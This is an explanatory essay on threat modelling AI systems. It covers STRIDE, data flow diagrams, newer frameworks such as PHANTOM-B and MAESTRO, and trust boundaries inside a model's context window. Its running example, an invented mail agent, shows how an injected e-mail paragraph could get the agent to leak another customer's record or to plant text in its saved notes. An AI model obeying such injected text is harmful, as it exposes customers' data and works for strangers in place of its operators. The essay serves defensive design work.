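# Threat modelling AI systems: the open problems of trust boundaries and immature defences

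## Threat modelling, and the questions AI systems raise for those who do it

Threat modelling is the practice of working out, before a system ships, what could go wrong with it and what to do about that. The resulting threat model is a structured document that records these findings alongside a description of the system. The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, a statement of principles by fifteen practitioners and academics, describes the activity as analysing "representations" of a system for security and privacy concerns. Because the analysis uses representations, a team can work from a whiteboard sketch months before there is any code to attack, while the design is still easy to change.

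### The four questions

Threat modelling is usually framed as four questions: "What are we working on?", "What can go wrong?", "What are we going to ..." and "Did we do a good job?" The wording comes largely from Adam Shostack, a consultant and trainer who spent nearly a decade at Microsoft and refined it between 2006 and 2014. *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* (Shostack, 2024) defends it almost word by word. Asking what a team is "working on" keeps attention on the part in progress, whereas asking what it is "building" tends to reopen decisions about finished parts, where changes are expensive. The second question avoids the word "threat" so that an executive or a new developer can answer it without learning the terminology first.

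A team can answer the third question by mitigating a risk, eliminating it, accepting it or transferring it to someone else. In one of Shostack's examples, a sign-up process collects pictures of identity documents, which the firm would have to protect even though it never uses them again. The sensible response is to stop collecting them. Departments also disagree over this question. *Threat Modeling Intensive with Complete AI* (Yun, 2026), a software engineer's account of helping to teach a course at Shostack's firm, describes how security engineers may find a threat and a mitigation, but a software manager may then put the work in the backlog because of a busy release cycle.

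The fourth question began as a mechanical check (is there a diagram, did we find threats, did we file tickets?) and grew to cover whether the work was effective and worth the time. The manifesto uses "good enough" instead of "good", which Shostack thinks is helpful for beginners but hard to judge over the long run.

Shostack's firm, Shostack + Associates, claims in *Threat Modeling LLMs* (2026) that the framework is now standard in industry and government, and names Anthropic, Google, MITRE and the FDA among its users. The firm has an interest in saying so, but OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, also sorts its own collection of threat modelling techniques by nearly the same four questions.

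### Data flow diagrams and STRIDE

Teams often answer the first question with a data flow diagram, which shows a system's processes, data stores and outside parties, and the flows between them. The notation dates from the 1970s. In the version Shostack + Associates recommend, a rounded rectangle stands for a process, a pair of parallel lines for a data store, a plain rectangle for a person or piece of code outside the team's control, and an arrow for a flow. Security practitioners later added a fifth symbol, a dashed outline, to mark a trust boundary, where privilege or the trust placed in data changes. Microsoft's *Data-flow diagram elements* gives the example of a user connecting to a secured corporate network over the internet.

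Course notes from Edinburgh Napier University require every flow to run to or from a process, a rule that helps to catch omissions. If the drawing has an arrow directly between two data stores, the team has forgotten the program that moves the data, and that program may well be the part worth attacking.

Once a team has the drawing, it can ask the second question about each part, and STRIDE is the most common prompt for doing so. Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg devised it at Microsoft in 1999 as a list of six kinds of threat. In an online shop, *spoofing* would be a stranger posing as a customer, and *tampering* would be someone changing the price in an order on its way to the checkout. *Repudiation* is a customer denying that they placed an order when the shop has no log to prove otherwise. *Information disclosure* is a leak of card numbers, and *denial of service* is a flood of requests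 that takes the site down. *Elevation of privilege* is a shopper finding a way to act as an administrator.

According to Shostack + Associates' *State of Threat Modeling 2024-2025*, 88% of respondents to a community survey said STRIDE was part of their company's strategy. Respondents were presumably keener on threat modelling than most, so the figure describes people who already do it rather than the software industry as a whole.

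### Language models, agents and prompt injection

A language model is a program that takes text and produces a plausible continuation, a small piece at a time. Developers train it on a very large body of writing, then train it further to follow instructions. At any moment it works from its context window, a single stream of text that holds the developer's instructions, the user's input, any data the surrounding software has retrieved, and the results of earlier steps.

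On its own, such a program only produces text. Developers extend it with tools, which are functions provided by ordinary software, such as a database search or a command to send a message. The model writes a request in an agreed format, and the surrounding software carries it out and adds the result to the context window. The model then continues, perhaps with another request. A language model that is connected to tools in this way and chooses its own next steps towards a goal is an agent. SANS's *SEC536*, the page for a course on testing AI systems by attacking them, lists the ingredients of an agent as business context, access to tools and permission to act, and says that people still threat model agents as if they were calculators.

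Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. In the direct form, the attacker types the text into the conversation. In the indirect form, the attacker places it in content the model reads while working, such as an e-mail, a web page or a shared document. The indirect form requires no account on the system, only a way to get text into that content, and the agent's user may never see the text.

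The difficulty is clearer when prompt injection is compared with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a form that expects a name or an address, and careless software passes them to the database to run. Programmers can reliably prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's data to the database separately, so that it never treats the data as a command. A context window has no such separation. *Understand How AI Systems Can Be Attacked, and Defend Them*, an opinion article published in Infosecurity Magazine in August 2026, argues that SQL injection exploits a flaw of syntax, while prompt injection exploits the model's intended function of acting on natural language. On this view, a complete fix is unlikely, and defenders can offer only statistical assurances. The argument is based on how the systems work and does not establish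 how much any particular defence reduces the risk.

How much a successful injection matters depends on the tools the model can use. Shostack + Associates describe the attacker as getting the model to do their bidding, and present systems can do a lot. A chatbot without tools can insult the attacker, but an agent with a mailbox can send messages to other people.

### The mail agent

The mail agent, an invented example, is an assistant that reads a firm's incoming mail, looks up customer records, keeps notes between sessions and sends replies. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* recommends starting with what a system does for the business, who interacts with it and what data it holds. The mail agent answers routine enquiries. The people who interact with it are customers, suppliers, anyone else who knows the firm's address, and the employees who write its standing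 instructions. It holds correspondence and customer files.

In its first design, the agent can look up any customer and write to any address, and no employee approves its replies before they go out. The model runs on the firm's own machines.

Microsoft's *Visualize risk* presents a data flow diagram as a table with one row for each interaction and a column for the boundary it crosses. The same format suits the mail agent. The model, the inbox and the outgoing mail service are processes, customer records and saved notes are data stores, and correspondents and employees are outside parties.

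| From | What flows | To | Crosses the edge of the firm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside sender | An e-mail and its attachments | Inbox | Yes |
| Employees | Standing instructions | Model | No |
| Inbox | The text of each new message | Model | No |
| Model | A search by name or account number | Customer records | No |
| Customer records | The matching record | Model | No |
| Model | Notes for later sessions | Saved notes | No |
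| Saved notes | Notes from earlier sessions | Model | No |
| Model | A reply and the address to send it to | Outgoing mail | No |
| Outgoing mail | The finished e-mail | Outside recipient | Yes |

The drawing has a single dashed line, around the firm, and two flows cross it. It also combines the model and the software that carries out its requests into one process, which hides the point between them where a check could go.

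Suppose an email contains an ordinary enquiry followed by a paragraph addressed to the assistant, with a request for another customer's details. Its text passes from the inbox into the context window, next to the employees' instructions. If the model treats the paragraph as another instruction, it searches the records and sends what it finds in a reply, both of which it has permission to do. Nobody has stolen a password or broken into a server, and each component has worked as designed. If the model copies the paragraph into its saved notes, the text will return in later sessions, even after someone has deleted the email.

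A reviewer who checked only the two flows across the dashed line would see ordinary incoming and outgoing mail and miss the harm, which arose between those flows, in the rows marked "No".

### Which AI, and for what use

People often use "threat modelling AI" to mean quite different jobs. Shostack + Associates' *Strategy for threat modeling AI* sorts these by who trains and runs the model, and by what the AI is used for. An organisation may train its own model, run one that somebody else trained (downloaded from a public repository such as Hugging Face, for instance), or call one that runs on another company's machines. The AI may be used for offence, such as writing a criminal's phishing campaign; defence, such as filtering spam and detecting fraud; business value, such as a customer chatbot; or software development, including efforts to secure the code.

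Shostack advises looking at the combination. A firm that runs a model for its customers has to put safety tools in place itself, while one that calls another company's model has to consider what information each call discloses. Offensive uses of AI matter even to organisations with no AI of their own, because these uses change what a defender must assume about tasks such as checking a caller's identity.

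The mail agent falls under business value, and in its first design the firm operates the model. If the firm called a provider's model instead, another dashed line would go around the model, and every e-mail and customer record in the context window would cross it. The open questions about trust boundaries and immature defences arise chiefly for organisations like this one, which operate or call a model for business or software work. A coding agent that reads bug reports from strangers and edits a company's programs is structured much like the mail agent. Such organisations did not train the model and usually cannot retrain it to remove a weakness, so they can mainly change the system around it. They still inherit faults from training through their supplier.

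### Who is asking, and what they do not know

The people who work on these problems form a loose community with no official professional body. Independent consultants and trainers such as Shostack do much of the writing. Threat Modeling Connect, a practitioners' network, runs a forum and the survey that found STRIDE so common; more than 60 organisations contributed to the survey report. OWASP keeps a general threat modelling project and separate lists of risks for AI applications. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry association, carries material on AI security on its website, including a survey of over 1,500 security executives and practitioners. The *Threat Modeling Community Group* at the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for the web, lists 77 participants from 26 organisations, including Google, Atlassian, several universities and OWASP. The memberships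 overlap, and Shostack, for example, is one of the manifesto's fifteen signatories.

On 6 August 2026 part of this community had an appointment in Las Vegas. Kymberlee Price, the chief operating officer of Shostack's firm, had announced that she and Shostack would host an open meetup on threat modelling AI systems at Black Hat, a large security conference. It was to last 45 minutes, without slides or an agenda, and anyone with a pass to the business hall could come. Price, in *Come think out loud with us*, gave the reason for holding it: prompt injection, poisoned training data, theft of models, third-party models of doubtful origin and unexpected behaviour in agents do not map cleanly onto STRIDE or onto PASTA, a seven-step method centred on business risk. She expected the conversation to cover four questions:

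- How can practitioners adapt existing frameworks to AI without starting again from nothing?
- Where do trust boundaries lie when a model can take actions on its own?
- What does "what are we going to do about it" look like when defences against AI threats are less mature and more expensive than those for traditional software?
- What have people actually tried, and what happened?

The plan also included a category for problems without good answers. In a second announcement, in *Black Hat Talks I'm Excited to Attend This Year (Kymberlee's version)*, Price cut the list to trust boundaries in agentic systems, responses when defences are immature, and whatever nobody has figured out yet.

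No public record of the discussion has come to light. The list is therefore evidence of which questions two experienced practitioners considered open in the summer of 2026, but it contains no answers. The hosts also have a stake in the subject, although they promised to attend as members of the community and not as company representatives. Their firm teaches threat modelling for AI, and Shostack had presented the firm's own list of AI threats, PHANTOM-B, at the same conference the day before.

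Others, however, describe similar difficulties. SC Media's *Black Hat* (2026) quotes Ben Hanson of the security company Zenity, who told an audience on the day of the meetup that "we don't know how to govern agency". In Threat Modeling Connect's *What's your biggest challenge with threat modeling right now?*, an undated forum thread, one practitioner says his main difficulty is extending threat modelling to AI. He finds that people are confused about what the components of an AI system are, and says the work gets harder with agents or with systems that fetch documents for a model to read. Another contributor, who threat models AI systems in his current job, disagrees about the document-fetching systems. He says they are not too bad once you understand how they are built, and he advises colleagues to build one.

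## Whether existing threat modelling methods fit AI systems

Critics object to both STRIDE's categories and its procedure when it is used on AI systems. Huang (2025), in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, writes that STRIDE does not cover poisoned training data or inputs crafted to fool a model, and that it works poorly for software that makes its own decisions. The objection to the procedure is that reviewers apply the categories to one component at a time, while an attack on an agent runs through several.

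The complaint about categories is easier to answer. Poisoning training data is a form of tampering, and a team that draws the training data as a data store will find the threat in the usual way. The team can miss it when the data belongs to a supplier and isn't in the diagram, as with the ready-made model inside the mail agent. A longer list of threats would remind the team to ask about that data, and several of the newer methods are largely such lists.

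### Attacks made of permitted steps

Schneider (2026), in *Threat modeling agentic AI*, sets out the complaint about procedure in detail, drawing on his own security reviews of agent systems. His argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A STRIDE review takes each component or flow in turn and asks what can go wrong there.
2. An attack on an agent consists of several steps, each of which the system permits.
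3. Every step therefore passes, and the review misses the attack.

He illustrates this with an imaginary review of an office assistant. Every component passes because the mailbox requires a login, the retrieval software filters its inputs, access controls protect the model's instructions, and every tool checks permissions. He thinks such a review would have missed EchoLeak, a critical flaw in Microsoft Copilot that required no click from the victim. He gives no figure for how often real reviews miss attacks of this kind.

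A fair test is the e-mail in which a stranger asks the mail agent for another customer's details. The stranger writes from a genuine address, so there is no spoofing at the inbox. The model already has permission to search every record, so the search gives it no new privilege. The record goes to a component that is allowed to read it, and the outgoing mail service accepts the model's requests by design. On this reading, the e-mail passes every row of the table.

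A more demanding reviewer would identify a risk of information disclosure in the outgoing mail, because the agent can send any record to any address, including to someone who should not have it. Elevation of privilege also applies if the reviewer considers the stranger instead of the model, since a stranger who previously could not search the customer records can now cause a search. The six categories can therefore describe the harm, but a reviewer will miss it if they check only whether each component has permission to act and don't consider whom it is acting for.

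Anyone who can send e-mail to the inbox can write to the saved notes through the model, but a reviewer has to trace the data flow back to the inbox to see this. A reviewer who looked only at the data store holding the notes would conclude that only the model can write to them. A data flow diagram also has no symbol for the delay before a saved note takes effect. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) gives time a separate axis in its layered model of where attacks can occur.

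### Attack trees, kill chains and ordinary diagrams

Security engineers had ways of describing sequences long before language models. An attack tree puts the attacker's goal at the top and the conditions for reaching it underneath, joined by AND where the attacker needs all of them and by OR where any one will do. For the mail agent, the goal might be "a stranger obtains another customer's record". Four conditions sit below it, joined by AND:

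- the stranger's text reaches the context window;
- the model follows it;
- the model can look up someone other than the sender;
- the outgoing mail service will deliver the result to the stranger.

The attacker needs all four, so the firm can block this route by removing any one of them. The tree also shows that two of the four are software permissions, which don't depend on how the model behaves.

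A kill chain is an ordered list of the stages of an intrusion. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, keeps a similarly structured catalogue of attacks on AI systems, called ATLAS. In *ThreMoLIA*, Jedrzejewski, Fucci and Adamov (2025) counted 14 tactics in ATLAS, from reconnaissance to the removal of data, and 58 techniques, six of them specific to language models.

Schneider accepts most of this. He says that reviewers miss an EchoLeak-style attack when they apply STRIDE to each component but catch it when they apply STRIDE to the attack path. He also uses attack trees. He is therefore objecting to the common habit of reviewing component by component, and he presents his approach as an addition to traditional threat modelling.

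Reviewing by component is still attractive in practice because, unlike a review by path, it has a natural end, when the team has covered every component. In a review by path, someone has to choose which goals and routes to draw, and an agent that picks its own next steps has many more possible routes than a program that runs in a fixed order. Schneider regards the goal as the hard part of an attack tree, since a vague goal such as "attacker compromises the agent" produces equally vague branches.

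Shostack (2026) goes further in defending the existing tools, arguing in *PHANTOM-B* that ordinary data flow diagrams need no extension to cover language models or the servers that connect them to tools. His example is a product that runs a model downloaded from Hugging Face. The usual shapes and arrows represent the model, its weights and the front end, and STRIDE applies to the whole drawing. The mail agent supports his claim about the symbols, because processes, stores and flows were enough to describe it. The checkpoint missing from its first drawing does not count against him, because the same notation can show the model and the software around it separately. It is harder to say whether a fixed drawing can represent boundaries that some writers say move at run time.

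### What the newer methods add

PHANTOM-B is Shostack's own answer to "What can go wrong?" for the parts of a system that use a language model. The name is an acrostic of eight threats, for which the white paper thanks ChatGPT. Each works as a prompt for discussion, as these questions about the mail agent illustrate:

| Prompt | A question for the mail agent's team |
|---|---|
| Prompt injection | What could a stranger's e-mail get the model to do? |
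| Hallucination | What if a reply promises a refund that the firm does not offer? |
| Anthropomorphization | Are we relying on the model to feel that a disclosure is wrong? |
| Non-explainability | Who might demand the reason for a reply, and could we give it? |
| Training issues | What do we know about the data behind this model? |
| Over-reliance | Which replies go out without anyone reading them? |
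| Missing security engineering | Who can read the saved notes, and do we log outgoing mail? |
| Biases | Do some groups of customers get worse answers? |

Shostack insists that PHANTOM-B's headings are prompts for finding threats, not categories, so a team need not argue about which heading a threat belongs under. He deliberately limited it to organisations that call a model, whether on their own machines or a provider's, and omitted the threats facing those who train one. STRIDE still covers the rest of the system. He also left out mitigations because other publications cover them and they change faster than the threats do. A team that finishes the exercise therefore has a list of problems but must still answer the third of the four questions, what to do about them.

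PHANTOM-B's design reflects a complaint that the older catalogues take too long to teach and often lead teams to findings that STRIDE would have produced or that nobody can act on, according to Shostack + Associates' account of the Black Hat talk. The firm says it refined PHANTOM-B on projects with large cloud companies and global banks, but it gives no figures from that work. The white paper's comparison of seven tools is Shostack's own assessment. It rates PHANTOM-B low for both effort to learn and effort to use. It rates the rival MAESTRO "very high" for effort to learn and high for effort to use, but marks it "not evaluated" in the remaining columns.

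MAESTRO takes the opposite approach and tries to cover everything. Huang, a co-chair of AI safety working groups at the Cloud Security Alliance, divides an agent system into seven layers:

1. foundation models;
2. data operations;
3. agent frameworks, the toolkits from which developers build agents;
4. deployment and infrastructure;
5. evaluation and observability, which includes logs and monitoring;
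6. security and compliance, which cuts across the others;
7. the agent ecosystem, where agents meet users, businesses and one another.

The team sorts its components into the layers, works through a list of threats for each one, and then looks for threats that cross layers. In Huang's example, an attacker enters through the hosting infrastructure and alters the agent's data store, which corrupts the model's next update. Finally, the team ranks the threats, plans mitigations, and implements and monitors them. Looking for threats that cross layers directly addresses the complaint about sequences. However, the lists are long. The seventh layer alone has 13 threats, including manipulation of agent marketplaces and registries, which the mail agent does not use.

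Huang's article also finds that six older methods, including STRIDE, each need adapting for agents, but he is arguing for his own framework, MAESTRO. *Securing Agentic AI* (Zambare, Thanikella and Liu, 2025) provides some outside experience of applying MAESTRO, in this case to a prototype agent that monitors network traffic. Experiments confirmed two threats: replayed traffic overloaded the agent, and altered log files corrupted its memory. Both measurably slowed the system. The paper concludes that MAESTRO is practical, which seems fair. It also calls STRIDE inadequate, but the two threats are textbook cases of denial of service and tampering, which are both STRIDE categories.

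OWASP's agentic guides catalogue threats and their mitigations. Schneider describes them as including a numbered taxonomy, a series of decisions that leads a team to the relevant families of threat, and playbooks of mitigations. A separate guide for systems with several agents adds four factors: unpredictable output, autonomy, agent identity management, and communication between agents. OWASP's Top 10 for Agentic Applications includes goal hijacking, tool misuse and memory poisoning, which all apply to the mail agent. In May 2026 OWASP linked the ten risks to AIUC-1, a standard against which outside auditors certify agents, but warned that a match shows relevance and "not sufficiency".

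Schneider's scenario-driven approach uses that library. The team divides the system into five zones (inputs, planning, tool use, memory, and communication between agents) and walks a concrete attack through them, asking at each step what would stop it and what happens if that control fails. The team then turns the worst scenarios into attack trees and matches the branches to OWASP's risks and to controls. Finally, it tries to defeat its own controls on paper and checks whether any session combines private data, untrusted content and a way to send information out. The mail agent combines all three every time it opens a message. Of the methods here, this one deals most directly with attacks made of permitted steps, but the only evidence that it finds more of them is Schneider's report of his own practice.

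*ASTRIDE* (Bandara, Hass and colleagues, 2025) makes the smallest change, adding a seventh category to STRIDE, "A", for attacks specific to AI agents. These include prompt injection, corrupted context, unsafe use of tools and subverted reasoning. The new category helps teams that would otherwise forget prompt injection. It does little to help them trace a sequence of attack steps, since a reviewer can write "prompt injection" next to the model without considering what the model could then do with the customer records.

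### Three methods on one firm's system

Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, applied several methods to the same commercial system rather than relying only on their creators' accounts. In June 2025 they searched Scopus, a database of academic publications, and found 337 candidate papers. Screening titles and abstracts left 137, and reading those in full left eight. The researchers wanted methods that addressed generative AI and had already been tried in a case study. Only two qualified, so they relaxed the case study requirement and admitted a third.

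The AI-as-a-Service framework lists STRIDE threats for four asset groups, namely data, model, environment and process. ADMIn organises threats around attacks on datasets, models and inputs. ThreatFinderAI adds assets such as prompts and pre-trained models to a data flow diagram, then uses software to identify possible threats from ATLAS and OWASP's AI Exchange.

The system belonged to a small or medium-sized firm and resembles the mail agent. It reads customers' e-mails and PDF attachments, consults customer records and writes market reports. Its diagram has 10 processes, three of which use a language model, along with seven data stores, 27 data flows and two outside parties. The researchers analysed only the processes they considered model-assisted (four in this part of the paper) and the data flows into and out of them. They then compared each method's findings with the ten categories in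 OWASP's list of risks for language model applications.

| OWASP category | AI-as-a-Service framework | ADMIn | ThreatFinderAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | No | Yes | Yes |
| Sensitive information disclosure | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Supply chain vulnerabilities | No | No | No |
| Data and model poisoning | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Improper output handling | No | No | No |
| Excessive agency | No | No | No |
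| System prompt leakage | No | No | No |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Misinformation | No | No | No |
| Unbounded consumption | Yes | Yes | Yes |

All the methods missed the same five of the nine applicable categories: supply chain vulnerabilities, improper output handling, excessive agency, system prompt leakage and misinformation. Excessive agency means that a model has more freedom or permission than its task requires, which is the flaw in the first design of the mail agent. Improper output handling means that other software acts on what the model produces without checking it. In both cases the danger arises after the model has responded, while the methods did best on what goes into the model. These results, from methods designed for AI, give some support to the complaint about procedure.

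The study cannot show that ordinary STRIDE fails, because nobody applied it to the system. The abstract's claim that traditional methods are insufficient was a premise of the research. The closest thing to a test is the STRIDE-based framework, which missed prompt injection. It did identify poisoning through the existing category of tampering, although its list does not name data poisoning. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues cite an earlier evaluation by Scandariato and colleagues, which found STRIDE fairly slow and liable to overlook threats, so a missed threat does not by itself show that the method is unsuited to AI.

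Some of the gaps may also come from the scoring, because the researchers matched each method's findings to OWASP's categories themselves and left out unclear matches. They report results for only one system, and their search found none of the newer methods described above. OWASP also has a 2026 edition of the list, cited in *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), a paper on prompt injection.

Seven members of the firm's development team then rated the methods on seven criteria, using a six-point agreement scale. ThreatFinderAI scored highest on all seven, especially for finding AI threats and for the effort regular use would require. ADMIn did less well on usefulness and clear mitigations, perhaps because much of it concerns attacks on models and the firm does not develop its own models. All three methods received their lowest scores on threats that involve people as well as technology.

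The developers had not used any of the methods, so their scores for effort are guesses. They had read a report on the results, which included the comparison with OWASP's list, so their scores for coverage are not independent of the researchers' own findings. Their written comments are more persuasive. One developer called prompt injection "a real eye-opener" and admitted that the team would not have noticed on its own that data could leak through cloud services. To adopt a method, developers wanted templates, short training and a connection to their existing ticketing system.

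### What surveys of practitioners add

An older survey shows how much the subject has changed. Between April and July 2023, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues questioned 271 people who worked with AI to find out whether the threat models in academic papers matched real systems (*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, 2024). In their field, a "threat model" is a set of assumptions about an attacker's knowledge, abilities and goals.

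A survey covered six well-studied attacks, including poisoning training data and stealing a model by querying it repeatedly. All six were possible somewhere in the sample, but research papers on these attacks often assumed the attacker had too much access. Most poisoning papers assumed control over 10 to 30% of the training data, while 71.6% of respondents said outsiders had no access to theirs. Papers on black-box evasion, in which an attacker fools a model without seeing inside it, typically assumed between 100 and 1,000 queries, a range that only 4.8% of respondents reported. Real systems tended to allow either very few queries or an unlimited number.

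It is still important to check what access an attacker really has, but the figures provide little evidence about agents. Grosse and colleagues did not test STRIDE or any similar method. They also did not send the questionnaire to people who said they worked only with products such as ChatGPT, so the mail agent's firm, which uses a model somebody else trained, might not have received it.

Two later studies also don't compare what practitioners find when they apply different threat modelling methods to an AI system. Threat Modeling Connect's survey, which found STRIDE in use almost everywhere, covers software in general. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) reports 25 interviews with people in security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's systems for attacks, about their use of language models and the risks.

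### Threat models drafted by language models

If the newer methods require longer lists and more paths, one option is to give the work to a language model. ThreMoLIA, a tool that Jedrzejewski and colleagues proposed with an industrial partner, would fetch design documents, earlier threat models and monitoring data, and use a language model to draft a threat model from them. Whenever a component changed, the tool would produce a new draft for people to review. It would also check each draft's format, test its content and give it a "health score".

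The 2025 paper describes a plan and reports only one trial, in which the researchers gave ChatGPT-3.5 Turbo, already an old model by then, a description of one simple application. The chatbot offered to analyse either the whole system or a single component and asked which framework to follow. This encouraged the researchers to continue, but the trial did not measure the quality of the chatbot's threat modelling. They say no agreed benchmark exists for judging a threat model, and their plan starts with building one.

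ASTRIDE has a working prototype in which three image-reading models separately examine a system diagram and a fourth model merges their findings into a single threat model. Bandara and colleagues trained the image-reading models on about 1,200 automatically generated records, and reserved a sixth of the data for testing. They reported how closely the models fitted the training and validation data, noted signs of overfitting, and showed some sample outputs. In one sample, a model found only prompt injection before this training and three kinds of threat afterwards.

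The paper describes the result as accurate but gives no score against threat models made by experts. Three findings are not necessarily better than one, since some may be wrong or trivial. The synthetic training data is also a problem, because a model can learn to reproduce the patterns of whatever generated the data, including the threats it usually left out.

Shostack + Friends Blog's *Mansplaining your threat model, as a service* doubts that chatbots will produce decent threat models soon, but allows that a draft may be better than no threat modelling, or than the work of people without training. Its main concern is that readers need some skill in threat modelling to judge the confident, tedious text that language models produce. Small changes in wording can also alter the output, so a firm that relies on such drafts has to build tests for them. The author discloses being on the advisory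 board of IriusRisk, which sells threat modelling tools.

This is a problem for ThreMoLIA, which is meant to reduce the need for security experts. Reviewers can see a false threat and challenge it, but noticing a missing one requires the expertise that the firm hoped to do without. Shostack describes a student of his who called a diagram drawn by a language model "pretty good" even though it had no trust boundaries and the class had already discussed why they matter.

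## What a trust boundary is, and why a language model strains the idea

A trust boundary is a line in a system across which privilege, or the trust placed in data, changes, but the teams that draw these lines disagree about what the term means. Threat Modeling Connect's *What's your definition of 'trust boundary'?*, a forum thread about the survey that found STRIDE so common, reports that 72% of organisations use trust boundaries in their threat models and that 64% of people define one as a group of things that share the same level of trust. Replies to the thread gave several other definitions, including a region where people expect a security policy to hold and a point where a user must prove their identity again.

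Shostack shortened "trust boundary" to "boundary" in the new edition of his textbook because some of his students got stuck on the meaning of "trust", according to Shostack + Friends' *Boundaries, Not Trust Boundaries (Threat Model Thursday)*.

### Three things the phrase covers

Part of the confusion arises because people use the one phrase for three things:

- **A change of privilege between principals.** A principal is a person, organisation or program whose authority stands behind an action. On one side of the line a principal may read or change something, and on the other side a different principal may not.
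- **A change in how far the system trusts data.** Text from a stranger may be false or malicious, so a program should not use it in the same way as text from its own developers.
- **The enforcement point.** This is the component that checks what crosses the line and can refuse it.

Security Innovation's *Create a Threat Model Step 3* (2011) distinguishes a change in access level, where an operation requires a particular role, from an entry point where the application might not fully trust incoming data. Mark Russinovich of Microsoft defines a security boundary in terms of enforcement, as "a wall through which code and data can't pass" unless a security policy authorises it. Shostack + Friends' *Why do we call them trust boundaries?* quotes his definition at second hand.

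In an ordinary web application all three usually coincide. Suppose a customer of an online shop wants to change the delivery address on an order. The browser sends the order number and the new address to the shop's server, which looks up who is logged in, confirms that the order belongs to that person, and rejects an address in the wrong format. The request comes from a browser the shop doesn't control, on behalf of someone who may change only their own orders. Once it passes the check, a program that can write to every order acts on it. Privilege and trust in the data both change at this check, so one dashed line is enough.

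Even here, lines of privilege don't always show which data can be trusted. If a customer writes a product review, the server stores it in the shop's database and later puts it on a page for other shoppers. The review crosses no line of privilege between the database and the server, since both belong to the shop, but a stranger wrote it, and storing it has not made it more trustworthy. If the server pastes it into the page unchanged, any program code in the review may run in other shoppers' browsers. Programmers prevent this by encoding the text so that a browser can only display it.

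### The rule that flows inside a zone are safe

A zone is the part of a system that a trust boundary encloses. Reviewers traditionally keep their work manageable by examining the flows that cross between zones and assuming that flows inside a zone are safe.

Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026) state this rule explicitly in *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems*. They modelled a medical assistant in which a language model answers patients' questions with help from health records, translation services and clinical databases. They drew eight zones: User, Healthcare Platform, External Resources, Orchestrator, LLM Interaction, External Communication, Model Management and Data Logging. The orchestrator is the agent software that plans tasks, calls other services and prepares text for the model. Nagaraja and Bahsi treated flows between zones as possible attack paths and assumed that flows within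 a zone were secure "due to mutual trust".

They then built an attack tree for an attacker who wants to interfere with medical procedures. They rated prompt injection the most feasible route, with a likelihood of 4 out of 5, because it needs neither medical knowledge nor special access. Of the four outcomes they examined, they gave misdiagnosis of a critical illness the highest risk score, 20 out of 25. The scores are the researchers' own judgments, which they still plan to check with clinicians and security practitioners.

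They could still see prompt injection under the rule, since the hostile text has to enter from another zone. The rule helps less with what happens after the text enters. One of their four risks is that one patient's details leak into another patient's session through shared memory. None of the eight boundaries separates one patient from another, so a reviewer who relied on the zones alone could easily miss this risk. In another of their attack paths, the attacker corrupts the intermediate data that the orchestrator stores and later reasons from. By their description, that data flow stays inside a single component. They found both problems by following an attacker's goal through the system.

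The rule gives worse guidance inside the context window. If the window is a single zone, everything in it is supposed to deserve the same trust, so a reviewer can stop checking at the point where a stranger's paragraph appears alongside the employees' instructions.

A reviewer could keep the rule by giving the model exactly as much trust as the least trusted input anywhere in its context window. Brauchler, who works on AI security at the consultancy NCC Group, recommends this in *When Guardrails Aren't Enough*, a 2025 Black Hat talk. On that view, the mail agent's model should be trusted no more than a stranger as soon as it opens a stranger's e-mail, even though it can search every customer record.

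The alternative is to draw the boundary inside the context window, between the instructions and the e-mail. That boundary would need an enforcement point, and the model is the only component that handles the text there.

### Why the model cannot be the check

The argument against giving the model this job has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A boundary needs a check that hostile input cannot persuade.
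2. A language model receives instructions and data in one stream, and both influence what it writes.
3. The model therefore cannot be the check that keeps them apart.

The shop's server satisfies the first premise. It compares the owner of an order with the customer who is logged in, and no wording in the request can change the result. The program may contain a mistake that an attacker exploits, but a programmer can find and correct it.

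A check can be worth having even if someone can talk their way past it, but its usefulness does not make it a trust boundary. Firms find receptionists useful, for example, although a visitor can persuade one to open a door. A careful firm still does not give the receptionist the key to the safe.

The second premise rests on how models work. A model splits its context window into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and works out how much each token should draw on the ones before it. Zhang, Huang and Gu (2026), in *Origin Is All You Need*, trace prompt injection to the standard formula for this step, known as attention:

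$$a_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}$$

Here $q_i$ and $k_j$ are lists of numbers that the model computes from tokens $i$ and $j$, and $d$ is the length of the lists. The higher the score $a_{ij}$, the more the model draws on token $j$ when it processes token $i$. The formula has no term for who wrote either token. Software can put a label such as "system" or "user" before each message, but the label is also text in the stream, and the model has to learn how to interpret it.

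A model can ignore many injected instructions, and a system that contains a model can still have trust boundaries. Those boundaries have to depend on something other than the model's judgment, such as an outgoing mail service that can send a reply only to the person who wrote in.

### The comparison with SQL injection

Parameterised queries reliably prevent SQL injection, which looks like the same problem. Suppose a firm's website lets visitors search for customers by surname. The program first sends the database a command with a gap for the surname, and the database works out what the command does before it takes the visitor's text. It then uses that text only as a value to compare with the stored surnames. If a visitor types a database command, the database looks for a customer with that surname and finds nobody.

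On 8 December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, its technical director for platforms research. He says he has noticed that many security professionals assume the two attacks are alike, which can lead them to choose the wrong defences. His example is a recruitment system that asks a model to score CVs, one of which contains a hidden instruction to approve the candidate. A database handles commands and values differently, so a defence can enforce the difference, but a model only ever predicts the next token from the text so far. He concludes that prompt injection may never be fully preventable in the way that SQL injection is.

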